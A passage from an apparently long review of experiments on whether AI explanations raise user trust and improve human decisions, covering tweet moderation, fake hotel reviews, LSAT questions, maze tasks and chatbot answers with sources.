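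A month later, in *explaining complex information to patients* (Reiter, 2024), he added a distinction missing from the 2019 paper, that professionals need much more trust in a tool to recommend it to a client than to use it themselves. He also described ChatGPT recommending a real local charity for people with anxiety but giving the address of a spam website. A convincing explanation of why the charity was suitable would not have helped a patient who followed that link.

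By 2025, Reiter gave lower priority, as a user, to how a model reaches its prediction. In *AI in Healthcare* (Reiter, 2025), he writes that he would rather know whether the model has properly considered his unusual circumstances and whether it is out of date. He says the same would apply if a bank refused him a credit card. *Patient-Centred Explainability in IVF Outcome Prediction* (Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues, 2025) supports part of this with four years of anonymous patient feedback, a survey and interviews. It found that patients need explanations that go beyond the features the model uses.

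Reiter does not withdraw his 2019 argument in these later posts, but they weaken its connection with interpretability. Tracing every activation in a model could show how it used a patient's age, but not why the developers left out smoking or whether treatment has improved since they collected their data.

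## Offensive tweets: does accuracy or explanation earn more trust?

In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (July 2019), Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert tested whether explanations raise users' trust in a text classifier. They also varied the classifier's accuracy to compare its effect on trust with that of explanations. The experiment began as a master's thesis, *Trust in automated decision making* (Papenmeier, 2019), which gives many of the detailed figures.

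### Nine versions of a moderation tool

The participants played a social media moderator for a company with an audience aged 15 to 20. They first labelled 15 tweets as offensive or not offensive on their own. Then they labelled 15 "very similar" tweets with help from an automatic system. These were the same tweets in a different order, so the researchers could see when people changed their minds. Finally, they filled in a questionnaire about trust. Of 327 people, 286 finished the study and passed an attention check. Each saw only one of nine versions of the system.

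The versions combined three classifiers with three kinds of explanation. The best classifier, a small neural network, was right on 97% of the test tweets. The middle one was a linear model that added up a weight for each word. The researchers weakened it on purpose by rounding every weight to 1 or −1, after which it was right on 76%. For the worst one, they trained the neural network on reversed labels, so it was right on only 3%.

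All versions showed the system's label, and some also highlighted four words in each tweet, which averaged 14 or 15 words. Truthful highlights marked words that had pushed the classifier towards its label, and nonsensical highlights marked random words. The researchers borrowed this set-up from a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues, in which people agreed to a small request more often when it came with a reason, even an empty one.

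To check that the truthful highlights were faithful, the researchers deleted all the other words and ran the classifier again. The neural network gave its original label for 97% of tweets. It also did so for 74% of tweets when given four random words, because these often included an important word. Some of the "nonsensical" highlights therefore made sense by accident, which may have made the two kinds look more alike to participants.

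### Trust ratings

The questionnaire, designed by Moritz Körber, has 19 statements that people rate on a five-point scale. These are the average scores:

| Classifier | Truthful highlights | Random highlights | No highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% accurate | 2.68 | 2.68 | 3.00 |
| 76% accurate | 2.63 | 2.21 | 2.63 |
| 3% accurate | 1.92 | 1.95 | 2.02 |

Papenmeier and colleagues conclude that accuracy mattered more than explanations, since trust fell with accuracy regardless of which highlights people saw. They also found that nonsensical explanations could lower trust. Random highlights reduced trust in the 76% classifier by 0.42 points. Good explanations did not make up for poor accuracy, because people trusted the 3% classifier about equally little with and without truthful highlights. No classifier earned more trust with highlights than without them, and even truthful highlights lowered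 the most accurate classifier's trust score by 0.31.

The conclusion about accuracy depends heavily on the classifier with 3% accuracy, which no company would release. Without highlights, raising accuracy from 3% to 97% increased trust by 0.98 points. Raising it from 76% to 97% increased trust by only 0.37 points, about as much as highlights could lower it. For systems that someone might use, this experiment does not show that accuracy matters more than explanation.

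Explanations did not increase trust in the bad classifier because participants could see that it was wrong almost every time. They had just labelled the same tweets themselves, and most people can judge whether a tweet is offensive. Explanations can more easily mislead users who cannot judge the answer for themselves.

It is less obvious why truthful highlights would lower trust in a good classifier. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that people expect a system to reason roughly as they do. A correct label alone fits that expectation, but highlights reveal statistical patterns that can look strange. Consistent with this, participants felt they understood the 97% classifier best when it gave no explanation, though the difference was small (4.1 out of 5, against 3.9 with truthful highlights). This account is only a hypothesis, because the researchers did not ask participants what they had expected.

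Participants also rated the classifier with 3% accuracy as much less predictable than the one with 97% accuracy (about 2.0 versus 3.0). But the two were equally consistent, and anyone who always did the opposite of what the less accurate one advised would have been right 97% of the time. Participants seem to have judged predictability by how often the system agreed with them.

### What people did

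The researchers measured behaviour by counting how often people switched from a correct label to the system's wrong one, as a share of the system's mistakes they saw. They call this observed trust, but it measures over-reliance. For the 97% classifier, the versions ranked in a different order on this measure than on the questionnaire.

| Version of the 97% classifier | Trust rating | People who saw it make a mistake | People who adopted the mistake |
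|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful highlights | 2.68 | 14 | 4 (29%) |
| Random highlights | 2.68 | 17 | 2 (12%) |
| No highlights | 3.00 | 23 | 1 (4%) |

People said they trusted the version without highlights most, but they were least likely to follow its wrong labels. This is the experiment's best-known result, and it is based on only seven cases in which someone changed their mind to match a wrong label. The 97% classifier made at most one mistake in each set of 15 tweets and none in some sets, so 42 of the 96 people who used it never saw a wrong label. If highlights made no difference, a split as uneven as 4 of 14 people with highlights against 1 of 23 without them would still occur about 6% of the time.

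The 76% classifier gives a better test, because everyone who used it saw several mistakes. The rates for this classifier were 9% with truthful highlights and 8% with random ones or none. Some of these changes may also have been second thoughts unrelated to the system, since no group labelled the tweets twice without help. Papenmeier and colleagues report that the difference for the 97% classifier is statistically significant, but they call their behavioural results ambiguous and say future research should validate the measure.

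Truthful highlights did not clearly help people accept good advice. In the thesis, when the 97% accurate classifier was right and the participant had been wrong, people switched to the right label 30% of the time with truthful highlights and 32% without any. The published paper gives 32% with truthful highlights and 26% without.

The researchers explain the mismatch using Langer's distinction between attentive and "mindless" states. People may have labelled tweets without much thought, so that any reason would sway them, and then thought more carefully when they filled in the questionnaire. A simpler explanation is that the questionnaire measured people's overall view of the system, while each label was a decision about one tweet. Someone can find a system odd overall and still change their mind about a tweet when the system highlights a swear word they had missed.

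Researchers who rely on questionnaires alone might therefore expect truthful highlights to make users of an accurate system more cautious, but the limited behavioural data suggest the opposite. Körber's questionnaire also includes statements about a person's general inclination to trust and their familiarity with automated systems. An explanation is unlikely to change those answers much, so averaging all 19 answers can hide a change in how people see the particular system.

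*It's Complicated* (Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues, 2022) re-examined how trust, accuracy and explanations relate. A survey of trust experiments, *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), lists the 2022 effects as mixed for self-reported trust and absent for behaviour. This makes the 2019 finding about following mistakes look less secure. Statements and behaviour still don't match, though, because some ratings changed while behaviour did not.

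### Explanations against outcome feedback

In the tweet experiment, people could judge accuracy only by comparing the system's labels with their own. Another way is to find out afterwards whether the system was right. Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, compared such feedback with explanations in two experiments with 1,511 people in total. They had presented an earlier version under the title *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?*

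Participants read about couples who had met through speed dating and estimated how likely each couple was to want a second date. They then saw the prediction of a model that was about 79% accurate and could revise their estimate. Some also saw a bar chart of the factors that most influenced the model's predictions overall, others saw a chart for that particular couple, and the rest saw no chart. In each group, some participants also learned the actual outcome after each couple. More accurate answers earned a higher bonus, so trusting a bad prediction could cost participants a little money.

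Ahn and colleagues measured how far people moved towards the model's prediction (the weight of advice). Feedback raised it by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. The charts raised it by 0.09 to 0.15, and in three of the four comparisons the margin of error included zero. The researchers conclude that interpretability brought no robust improvement in trust. That is fair, but all four estimates were positive, so the charts may have had a small effect. The margins of error for charts and feedback overlap, so it is less certain how much stronger feedback's effect is than that feedback works more reliably.

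Neither method made people much better at the task. Feedback clearly reduced their errors in only one of the two experiments, and the charts didn't clearly reduce them in either. One reason is that feedback made people overreact. For example, someone might first say 40%, see the model's 60% and then answer 80%. The share of answers that overshot the advice in this way rose from 8.5% without feedback to 21.3% with it, and the share that moved away from the advice rose from 3.2% to 6.6%. People also relied less on the model right after its advice had made their answer worse, although on average it predicted better than they did.

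Other experiments also find that evidence of accuracy strongly influences trust. In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) showed people a model's accuracy and its confidence in its predictions. Accuracy generally had the larger effect on both trust ratings and willingness to follow the model, especially once people had seen it perform.

### Wrong scores for job applicants

*Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026, *International Journal of Human-Computer Studies*) gives better evidence that explanations can change behaviour without changing stated trust. In the study, 218 people rated how well six applicants suited a job as an insurance and finance clerk. Participants saw each applicant's CV and a suitability score from an algorithm. The score matched an earlier assessment by psychology graduate students for three applicants and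 was 40% too low for the other three.

Half of the participants also saw a bar chart of how five factors, such as English skills, had affected the score. When the score was too low, the bars were too low as well, which should have helped people notice the error. For instance, one chart showed the final grade as a strong disadvantage, although the applicant's CV listed an above-average grade.

Accuracy again affected trust, which averaged 2.97 out of 5 with accurate scores and 2.53 with wrong ones. Participants' own ratings differed from the accurate scores by 14.7 points on average and from the wrong ones by 26.9, so they noticed at least some of the errors. The charts made people feel they understood the algorithm better (3.0 against 2.6) but did not change how much they said they trusted it. Yet when the scores were wrong, people who saw charts stayed closer to them than people who did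 not, while the charts made little difference when the scores were accurate.

The charts therefore increased over-reliance, which a trust questionnaire would have missed. The effect was small, and Hunsicker and colleagues found it in an exploratory analysis after their hypothesis about explanations had failed. But the finding is based on the answers of all 218 people, so it is more convincing than the seven changes of mind in the tweet experiment.

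The same experiment tested the idea that trust falls when a system violates people's expectations. After each applicant, participants rated whether the score was what they had expected. Once the researchers controlled for these ratings, accuracy had no remaining effect on stated trust. This supports the explanation Papenmeier and colleagues proposed for the tweets. But participants rated expectation and trust at the same time, so both ratings may simply reflect whether they agreed with the score.

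### Lower trust as a success

Lower trust is sometimes the right result of an explanation. When people saw that a classifier recognised wolves by the snow in the background, they were right to trust it less. The 3% tweet classifier is not an example of this, though, because people distrusted it just as much without highlights.

The lower rating for the 97% classifier may have been partly justified. When the researchers cut each tweet to its single most important word, this classifier still gave its original label 97% of the time. Someone who studied the truthful highlights could reasonably have concluded that it mostly reacts to individual words and might miss an insult that contains no offensive words. The researchers did not test the classifier separately on such insults, so nobody knows whether the lower rating was more accurate.

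However, a good explanation should also help people tell better systems from worse ones, and the truthful highlights reduced the difference in trust between the 97% and 76% classifiers from 0.37 points to 0.05. The results for random highlights don't support the defender's case either. People reasonably trusted the 76% classifier less when it seemed to have bad reasons, but they were reacting to a fault in the explanations, since others had seen the same classifier without highlights and trusted it more.

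A better defence is that coloured words and bar charts are poor explanations. They do not resemble the narratives Reiter had in mind, and other designs have done better. Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2023), in *It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid*, varied accuracy and explanations in a repeated legal task. Ahn and colleagues report that the study's human-like explanations had no general effect on trust but raised trust in the accurate model. *Reflections on a Transdisciplinary Study on XAI and Trust* reports on three studies of AI-assisted mushroom hunting, where a wrong answer could be dangerous. It concludes that visual explanations can lead to more adequate trust and better decisions.

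Explanations also cannot work if people ignore them. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports the surprising result that many participants in its online study spent little time on the explanations and did not always consider them in detail. Inattention might account for some of the weak effects in other experiments. This only partly defends explanations, because a busy moderator may be no more attentive than a paid participant.

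The tweet experiment also didn't test plausible but unfaithful explanations, which are the most worrying kind. Random highlights are unfaithful, but they often look wrong too. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues gave people plausible but unfaithful explanations of an AI's predictions about which Eurovision songs had won. These people were less likely to follow the AI than those who saw no explanation. That is reassuring, but the participants tended to rely on their own intuition about the songs, and they may be easier to persuade on subjects where they have none.

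Outcome feedback is not always practical either. A moderator may never learn whether a deleted tweet would have upset anyone, and a doctor may wait years to find out whether a prediction was right. They can still check test results, but these describe average performance and cannot show whether the system is wrong about the case in front of them.

Papenmeier points out, based on the trust ratings, that if people trust an accurate system most when they cannot see how it works, a company that only wants trust should improve accuracy and hide how the system works. This would suit a bank that uses such a system to assess loans, but not a customer who has been refused a loan and wants to know whether the decision was fair.

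## Hotel reviews, beer reviews and law-school questions: do explanations improve decisions?

An explanation can make people follow a model more often while barely improving their decisions, as in the invented example of 100 reviews. To test whether real explanations do better, researchers need tasks with known correct answers, so they can compare the accuracy of people alone, the model alone and the two together.

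### Fake hotel reviews

Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. The genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor, and paid workers wrote the fakes. The model, a linear classifier that adds up a weight for each word, correctly classified 87% of the 320 reviews in the experiment, none of which were in its training data. Each version of the task had 80 participants, who each judged 20 reviews and earned a small bonus for every right answer.

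| What people saw with the review | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| The model's label | 61.9% |
| The label and two similar training reviews | 69.7% |
| The label and highlighted words | 72.5% |
| The label and a statement that the model is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |
| *Model alone* | *87.0%* |

Highlights without the label helped only slightly, and even this small benefit may have depended on the practice examples. The highlights marked the ten words with the largest weights but did not show whether a word suggested that the review was genuine or fake. One participant reported looking for "my" and "I" because a fake review in the practice round was full of them.

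When people could see the model's label, highlights raised their accuracy by 10.6 percentage points, almost as much as telling them how accurate the model was. This is weaker evidence for explanations than it seems, because a person who copied every label without reading the reviews would have scored 87%, far above the best group.

Some simple arithmetic shows why gains come so easily here. Suppose someone who is right in a share $h$ of cases works with a model that is right in a share $m$. They accept its answer blindly in a share $s$ of cases, chosen without regard to whether it is right, and decide alone in the rest. Their accuracy is then

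$$h + s\,(m - h).$$

With $h$ at 51.1% and $m$ at 87%, accuracy rises by 3.6 points for every additional 10% of labels that people accept blindly. If they accepted 60% blindly, they would reach 72.6%, about what people achieved with highlights. The improvement is therefore no evidence that highlights helped anyone judge a review.

The reliance data support the same conclusion. People who saw the label and highlights followed the label 78.7% of the time. Following a right label raises both agreement and accuracy, while following a wrong one raises agreement but lowers accuracy. Together, the two figures imply that people followed about 79% of the right labels and 74% of the wrong ones, so they hardly distinguished between good and bad advice.

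Even meaningless additions made people follow the model more. When Lai and Tan highlighted random words, people followed 73.4% of the model's labels, significantly more than with no highlights. Real highlights raised this share further, so their content had some effect. People also relied on the model more when falsely told it was 50% accurate than when given no figure, although a model with that accuracy would be no better than guessing between two options. The increase largely disappeared when the researchers added that the model was right "5 out of 10 times".

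### When people and model are equally good

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed the same weakness in other experiments. They list seven with comparable figures, and in each one the model alone did better than people who had its help and explanations. In one on nutrition, for example, people alone scored 46%, people with the model 74% and the model alone 75%. Explanations had brought people's accuracy closer to the model's, but if accuracy were the only goal, it would have been better to use the model alone.

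Bansal and colleagues therefore chose examples on which people and the model were about equally accurate, so that $m - h$ was close to zero and blind acceptance gained nothing. They recruited 1,626 online workers for three tasks and kept about 100 in each version of each task. In two tasks, workers decided whether reviews were positive or negative, with 50 beer reviews in one task and 50 book reviews in the other. The third used 20 logic questions, each with four possible answers, from a preparation book for the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. The model, a close relative of BERT, was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. In pilot tests, people working without the model scored 87% on beer reviews, 85% on book reviews and 67% on LSAT questions.

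Some participants worked alone. Others saw the model's answer and its confidence, such as 62.7%, and the rest also saw one of these explanations:

- **One-sided:** reasons for the model's answer.
- **Two-sided:** reasons for its answer and for the next most likely one.
- **Adaptive:** one-sided when the model was confident, two-sided when it was not.

For the reviews, the explanations were words highlighted by LIME, and in some versions phrases that one of the researchers had picked by hand. No automatic method produced reasonable explanations for the LSAT questions, so the researchers used written arguments of up to two sentences. They took the arguments for right answers from the preparation book and made up arguments for wrong answers in the same tone, so both kinds were about equally polished.

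Participants learned after every item whether they had answered correctly. On the reviews, they earned an extra bonus for scoring above 90%, so copying the model, which was 84% accurate, would not earn it.

On all three tasks, people who saw the model's answer and confidence did better than either people or the model alone. On beer reviews they scored 89%, against 82% for people alone and 84% for the model alone. Compared with people alone, accuracy rose by a fifth on LSAT questions (in relative terms) but by only 2.2% on book reviews. None of the explanations improved significantly on showing just the answer and confidence. With one-sided highlights, for example, people scored 88% on beer reviews.

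### Why more agreement did not bring more accuracy

The averages combine two opposite effects. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, one-sided explanations made people more likely to accept the model's advice, whether it was right or wrong. As a result, people who saw these explanations did better than those who saw only the model's confidence when the model was right, and worse when it was wrong.

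A large increase in over-reliance can leave average accuracy almost unchanged, because a fairly accurate model gives much more right advice than wrong advice. In the beer task, the model was right on 42 reviews and wrong on 8. Suppose (with invented rates) that explanations make people accept an additional 1% of the right labels and an additional 5% of the wrong ones. The first effect raises accuracy by 0.84 percentage points and the second lowers it by 0.80, so the average hardly changes.

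Book reviews were an exception, as one-sided explanations improved accuracy by 5% on the reviews that the model got wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of these mistakes were obvious to people, who then learned to rely on the model less. Among participants whose comments the researchers analysed, about 30% said they mostly ignored the model on this task, compared with 11% on the LSAT. So the paper's general conclusion, that explanations made people accept advice whether or not it was right, does not fit all three tasks equally well.

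The confidence scores also left little for explanations to add. The model correctly labeled 24 of the 25 beer reviews it was most confident about and 18 of the other 25. Someone who accepted its labels for the first group and judged the second alone, with the usual 82% accuracy, would score 89% overall, the same as people achieved with confidence scores.

To improve on this, an explanation would have to expose the one confident mistake or help people with the reviews they found hard. Highlighting the positive words in a mixed review does neither, since the reader can already see those words. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed these data and similarly found that the sentiment explanations contained little useful information that people did not already have. The paper also reanalysed an earlier experiment on deceptive text, in which explanations did reliably improve decisions.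 People are bad at spotting deception, so an explanation can add more to what they already know.

Adaptive explanations, which were meant to reduce over-reliance, made people agree with the model less when it was unsure but did not significantly improve accuracy. Doubting a label only helps if the person can then work out the right one, which may be difficult on uncertain reviews. Participants liked the adaptive version with hand-picked phrases, though it did not make their decisions more accurate. On beer reviews, 70% found the AI's help useful with this version, compared with 57% with confidence scores alone.

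The participants were online workers doing short tasks, and they saw the model's answer before forming their own. Bansal and colleagues think this order may have made it hard to reason independently. The results may not carry over to doctors or lawyers, or to a design in which people answer first.

### A quiz partner for experts and novices

The value of an explanation also depends on what the reader knows. In the trivia game Quizbowl, players receive a question word by word, with the hardest clues first, and can interrupt to answer. They gain ten points for a right answer and lose five for interrupting with a wrong one. Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *What can AI do for me?*, gave players a computer partner that updated its guesses every four words. Depending on the question, players might see its ten best guesses with scores, highlighted words in the question, or passages from Wikipedia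 and old quiz questions that supported its top guess.

The analysis covered 30 quiz enthusiasts, who gave 1,983 answers, and 30 online workers, who gave 600. Highlights helped the enthusiasts most, and showing passages alongside the highlights helped them further. The online workers, who were novices, gained most from the passages. Adding highlights didn't help them further, perhaps because they had too much to read.

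Without help, novices waited much longer than experts before answering. When they had help, they interrupted about as early as the experts but were right less often. Feng and Boyd-Graber conclude that novices trusted the computer too much, whereas experts could dismiss its bad suggestions. The experts competed against each other while the novices played alone, so the comparison is imperfect.

One question asked for an essay whose author had refused to pay a poll tax. Three experts who saw a supporting passage about Thoreau correctly answered *Civil Disobedience* before reading half the question. No expert without the passage got it right before 72% of the question had appeared. An expert can recognise immediately that such a passage fits, but someone who has never heard of the essay has to trust the computer.

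Even experts could misread the evidence. On another question, the computer correctly guessed Copernicus, and its passage described the preface to his book as "not actually by him". Three experts rejected the guess, and Feng and Boyd-Graber suspect that the "not" confused them.

### Toxic comments and an unreliable model

Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020), in *Feature-Based Explanations Don’t Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, gave people a model that was less accurate than they were. Participants read 48 comments from Wikipedia discussions and estimated what percentage of other readers would call each one toxic, choosing from four ranges (0–25%, 25–50% and so on). The correct answers came from a separate group of 54 people who had rated each comment. The researchers deliberately included many comments that the model had misjudged, so it was right on only 37.5% of the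 48. They told participants that the model was not entirely reliable.

| What people saw | Accuracy | Agreement with model | Toxic comments missed | Harmless comments called toxic | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment only | 54.4% | 43.2% | 27.6% | 17.9% | 10.2 |
| Highlights | 51.4% | 43.6% | 35.3% | 13.3% | 9.8 |
| Prediction | 52.5% | 53.5% | 31.5% | 16.0% | 11.9 |
| Prediction and highlights | 52.4% | 53.3% | 33.7% | 13.9% | 10.0 |

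Each version had 80 participants. Seeing the prediction raised agreement with it by about ten points, although people would have done better to ignore it. Highlights did not change this effect, and none of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant.

Highlights shown without the model's prediction made people miss more toxic comments but wrongly flag fewer harmless ones. Carton and colleagues think readers concentrated on the marked words and overlooked problems elsewhere. When the model classified a comment as harmless, it usually marked little or nothing, and people were less inclined to question a lack of highlights than to question highlighted words. A moderator whose main duty is to catch abuse would be worse off with such highlights, even if accuracy stayed the same.

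The clear benefit of highlights was speed. Seeing a prediction alone slowed people down by 1.7 seconds per comment, presumably because they had to reconcile it with their own opinion. Adding highlights removed the delay. Highlighting toxic keywords worked about as well as the more sophisticated method.

In *Can Interpretability Layouts Influence Human Perception of Offensive Sentences?* (2024), Freitas dos Santos, Osman and Schorlemmer asked 114 people whether sentences were racist or misogynistic, before and after showing them how relevant each word was to the model. None of the three displays they tested significantly changed people's ratings.

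### Making the answer cheaper to check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023), the best-known account of these mixed results, argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps a person verify the answer. Most explanations instead describe how the model reached its answer, which may help with debugging but does not show whether the answer is right.

Highlighted text is enough to verify some answers but not others. If a model says that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights that statement in a trusted encyclopaedia, the reader can confirm the answer in seconds. If it calls a film review positive and highlights praise for the special effects, the reader still has to check the rest of the review, which may end with a negative verdict.

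Fok and Weld compare good explanations to solutions of certain mathematical puzzles, which are hard to find but easy to check. If a person can perfectly recognise the model's right answers and solves the other cases alone, their accuracy is

$$m + (1 - m)\,h.$$

This is higher than $h$ even for a terrible model. In their example, a person with 80% accuracy who uses a model with 10% accuracy reaches 82%. For the beer reviews, the formula gives about 97%, assuming people do as well on the model's mistakes as on other reviews. People shown one-sided highlights actually scored 88%, so the highlights were far from allowing such a check.

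On this account, the faithfulness of an explanation does not matter for an individual decision. An unfaithful explanation can still show that an answer is right, as Haiku's schoolbook method did for 36 + 59, while a list of thousands of weights may be useless even if it is faithful.

Fok and Weld also question the usual definition of over-reliance. If a model is right 99.999% of the time and a person 60%, it makes sense for the person to follow the model, even in the rare cases when it is wrong. Fok and Weld would judge reliance by whether the model was expected to do better than the person. By that standard, the people who followed wrong labels on hotel reviews acted sensibly, at least if they knew how accurate the model was.

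All 29 earlier results in their survey fit the account. In 21, the explanations did not allow verification and there was no complementary performance. Three more, including Bansal's sentiment and LSAT tasks, showed complementary performance, but people achieved it without explanations too. Explanations allowed verification only in the remaining five, all of which showed complementary performance.

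This is less impressive than it looks, because Fok and Weld themselves classified the explanations after the results were known. They count the quiz game among their five successes, but Bansal and colleagues say it did not show complementary performance. Feng and Boyd-Graber did not report how well the computer alone did on their questions, so we can't tell from their paper who is right.

### The maze experiments

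Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested a related idea directly. They see over-reliance as a choice in which people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. In a simple version of this reasoning, a person who receives a reward $b$ for a right answer will check the model if

$$(1 - m)\,b > c,$$

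where $c$ is the cost of checking, including any effort needed to correct a mistake. An explanation reduces over-reliance if it lowers $c$ enough. If the task is so easy that people can solve it at a glance, or if the explanation takes as long to check as the task takes to solve, it will make little difference.

In five experiments, 731 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people had managed alone in pilot tests. The explanation was a highlighted path from the start to the suggested exit, which went through a wall when the suggestion was wrong.

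The researchers varied the costs and benefits one at a time:

- **Harder mazes.** Highlighted paths made no clear difference in mazes of 10 × 10 or 25 × 25 squares. In 50 × 50 mazes, they reduced over-reliance and raised accuracy.
- **Harder explanations.** When the path appeared as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), people over-relied more than with a highlighted path, and about as much as with no explanation.
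- **Obvious mistakes.** When the path changed colour after crossing a wall, over-reliance fell to zero. Only 15 people saw this version.
- **Higher rewards.** People over-relied less when a right answer earned 50 cents instead of 1 cent. By the formula above, catching the AI's mistakes was worth up to 10 cents per maze with the higher reward and 0.2 cents with the lower one.

In a final experiment, people put a higher monetary value on explanations when mazes were harder and when the explanations were easier to understand. The account wrongly predicted that highlighted paths would also reduce over-reliance in the medium-sized mazes, which Vasconcelos and colleagues suspect were still not hard enough.

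These experiments are better evidence than the survey because the researchers changed how much effort checking took and observed the effect. But mazes are an ideal case for checking explanations. Everyone knows that a path must not cross a wall, and the simulated AI's explanation always contained a visible error when its answer was wrong, whereas a real text model's explanation may not.

### Does the account fit the text tasks?

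The hotel and beer reviews fit this account well. A highlighted "my" cannot prove that a review is fake, and reading only the highlights in a beer review cannot replace reading the whole review, which took people about 17 seconds. In the comments that Bansal and colleagues analysed, 29 people said they used the explanations to skim, and 17 said they used them to check the model's reasoning. The quiz also fits if we add that checking requires knowledge. For example, a passage about Thoreau is easy to check only for someone who can connect it with the question.

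In the toxic-comment task, highlights made people faster but also drew their attention away from evidence they needed. Saving effort is therefore not enough, and an explanation also has to make it easier to check whether the answer is right.

Explanations in sentences may work better than coloured words for judging toxicity. *BiasX* (2023) tested short statements of the prejudice that a post implies on more than 450 people, and found that they helped moderators recognise subtly toxic posts. A moderator can judge whether such a statement is a fair reading of the post, which is difficult with a few coloured words. But when the model missed the hidden prejudice, its explanations could be unhelpful or even harmful.

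The evidence on law-school questions has become harder to interpret, because *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports much better results than Bansal's experiment. People who saw explanations written by a language model answered 72.5% of LSAT questions correctly, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only the model's answer and 55.5% for those who saw explanations by experts. The model alone answered 60% correctly. People who saw its explanations accepted 89.2% of its right answers and answered correctly on 47.5% of the questions it got wrong. Both rates were the highest of any group, so the explanations did more than persuade people to agree with the model.

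The difference may arise because readers can check a logical argument step by step. When a language model argues for a wrong answer, the gap in its reasoning may be visible, whereas Bansal's team had written their arguments for wrong answers to match their arguments for right ones. This would support Fok and Weld's general idea, although they had classified the earlier LSAT explanations as impossible to verify. But nobody measured how hard either set of explanations was to check, and researchers who judge this only after seeing the results can make the account fit any outcome.

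LSAT experiments with language models do not all agree either. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) cites one from 2025 in which a language model's answers raised people's accuracy by 10%, but people with the model scored 4% lower than the model alone.

Other recent experiments suggest that explanations can help even when people seem unable to check the answer themselves. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people had to tell whether a person or an AI had written a text. From the text alone, they were right 50.2% of the time, no better than guessing. Several ordinary kinds of explanation helped them recognise human writing, but left their accuracy on AI-written texts at or below 50%. The researchers then trained a language model to write explanations that improved people's decisions, using a simulator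 based on real human decisions. With these explanations, people were right 63.8% of the time.

No explanation can prove who wrote a text, so this result fits poorly with a strict version of the account. It fits better with the idea that explanations help when they give people information they lack, such as which features of a text to look for. The same training could also have made the explanations more persuasive, which would raise accuracy if the model was usually right. An LLM used in place of a participant scored 76.4% with explanations from before this training, so those explanations apparently already contained useful information that people could not use.

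In *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users’ decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025), 288 people decided on loan applications with different kinds of explanation for an AI's decisions. Showing which features had mattered to the AI did not improve accuracy. Counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have to change for the AI to decide differently, did improve it, although people found them less understandable. People who saw counterfactuals relied more on the AI when it was right, but these explanations do not let anyone verify whether a borrower will repay, so the gain may have come more from accepting the AI's decisions than from checking them.

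Explanations may mainly make people feel more certain when there is no agreed correct answer. In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), 124 people classified the political leaning of news articles. GPT's explanations raised their confidence whether or not GPT's label matched the label assigned to the publisher.

The task closest to Fok and Weld's Einstein example is checking an AI's answer against a document. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) gave some people the whole document, others the most relevant passages, and others an explanation by a language model. Both passages and explanations made checking faster without reducing overall accuracy. People who saw passages relied on the AI less than those who had only the document, while people who saw explanations relied on it more and were worse at detecting its errors. For longer answers such as lists and summaries, both aids somewhat lowered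 accuracy compared with the document alone.

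## Chatbot answers with written explanations and sources

Most of the explanations in earlier experiments took extra work, such as running LIME or writing arguments by hand. A chatbot writes its own explanation, usually without being asked and with almost no extra work. However, this explanation is not guaranteed to match the computation that produced the answer, as Haiku's account of 36 + 59 showed.

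In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) think chatbots probably explain so much because people prefer long replies and developers train models on those preferences. They use "explanation" for the details that support an answer, whether or not those details describe how the model reached it. Of the 16 people they watched use ChatGPT in June 2024, nine treated its replies as somewhat faithful accounts of how it produced them, often because it gave steps or cited sources. One participant who knew the technology well objected that ChatGPT was merely "trained to provide answers that look like an explanation".

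ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 of 48 tasks, and the 16 participants submitted the wrong answer in nine of these. They then repeated the tasks with suggestions for follow-up prompts, such as asking for a step-by-step explanation or telling ChatGPT it was wrong. They submitted the same answer as before in 44 of 47 tasks, but their confidence rose in 19 and fell in eight.

### The same fluency for right and wrong answers

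Kim and colleagues then ran a controlled experiment with 308 online participants. Each answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. They had help from a fictional chatbot called Theta, but the researchers did not tell them that it was right half the time. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly.

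The researchers got the explanations by asking ChatGPT why the right answer was correct and then, in the same words, why the wrong answer was correct. It wrote a fluent paragraph for each. Some of Theta's replies also included three links, which the researchers took from the AI search engine Perplexity. Participants could open the links but were asked not to do their own searches.

| What Theta showed | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Accuracy of final answers |
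|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Answer and links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Answer, explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

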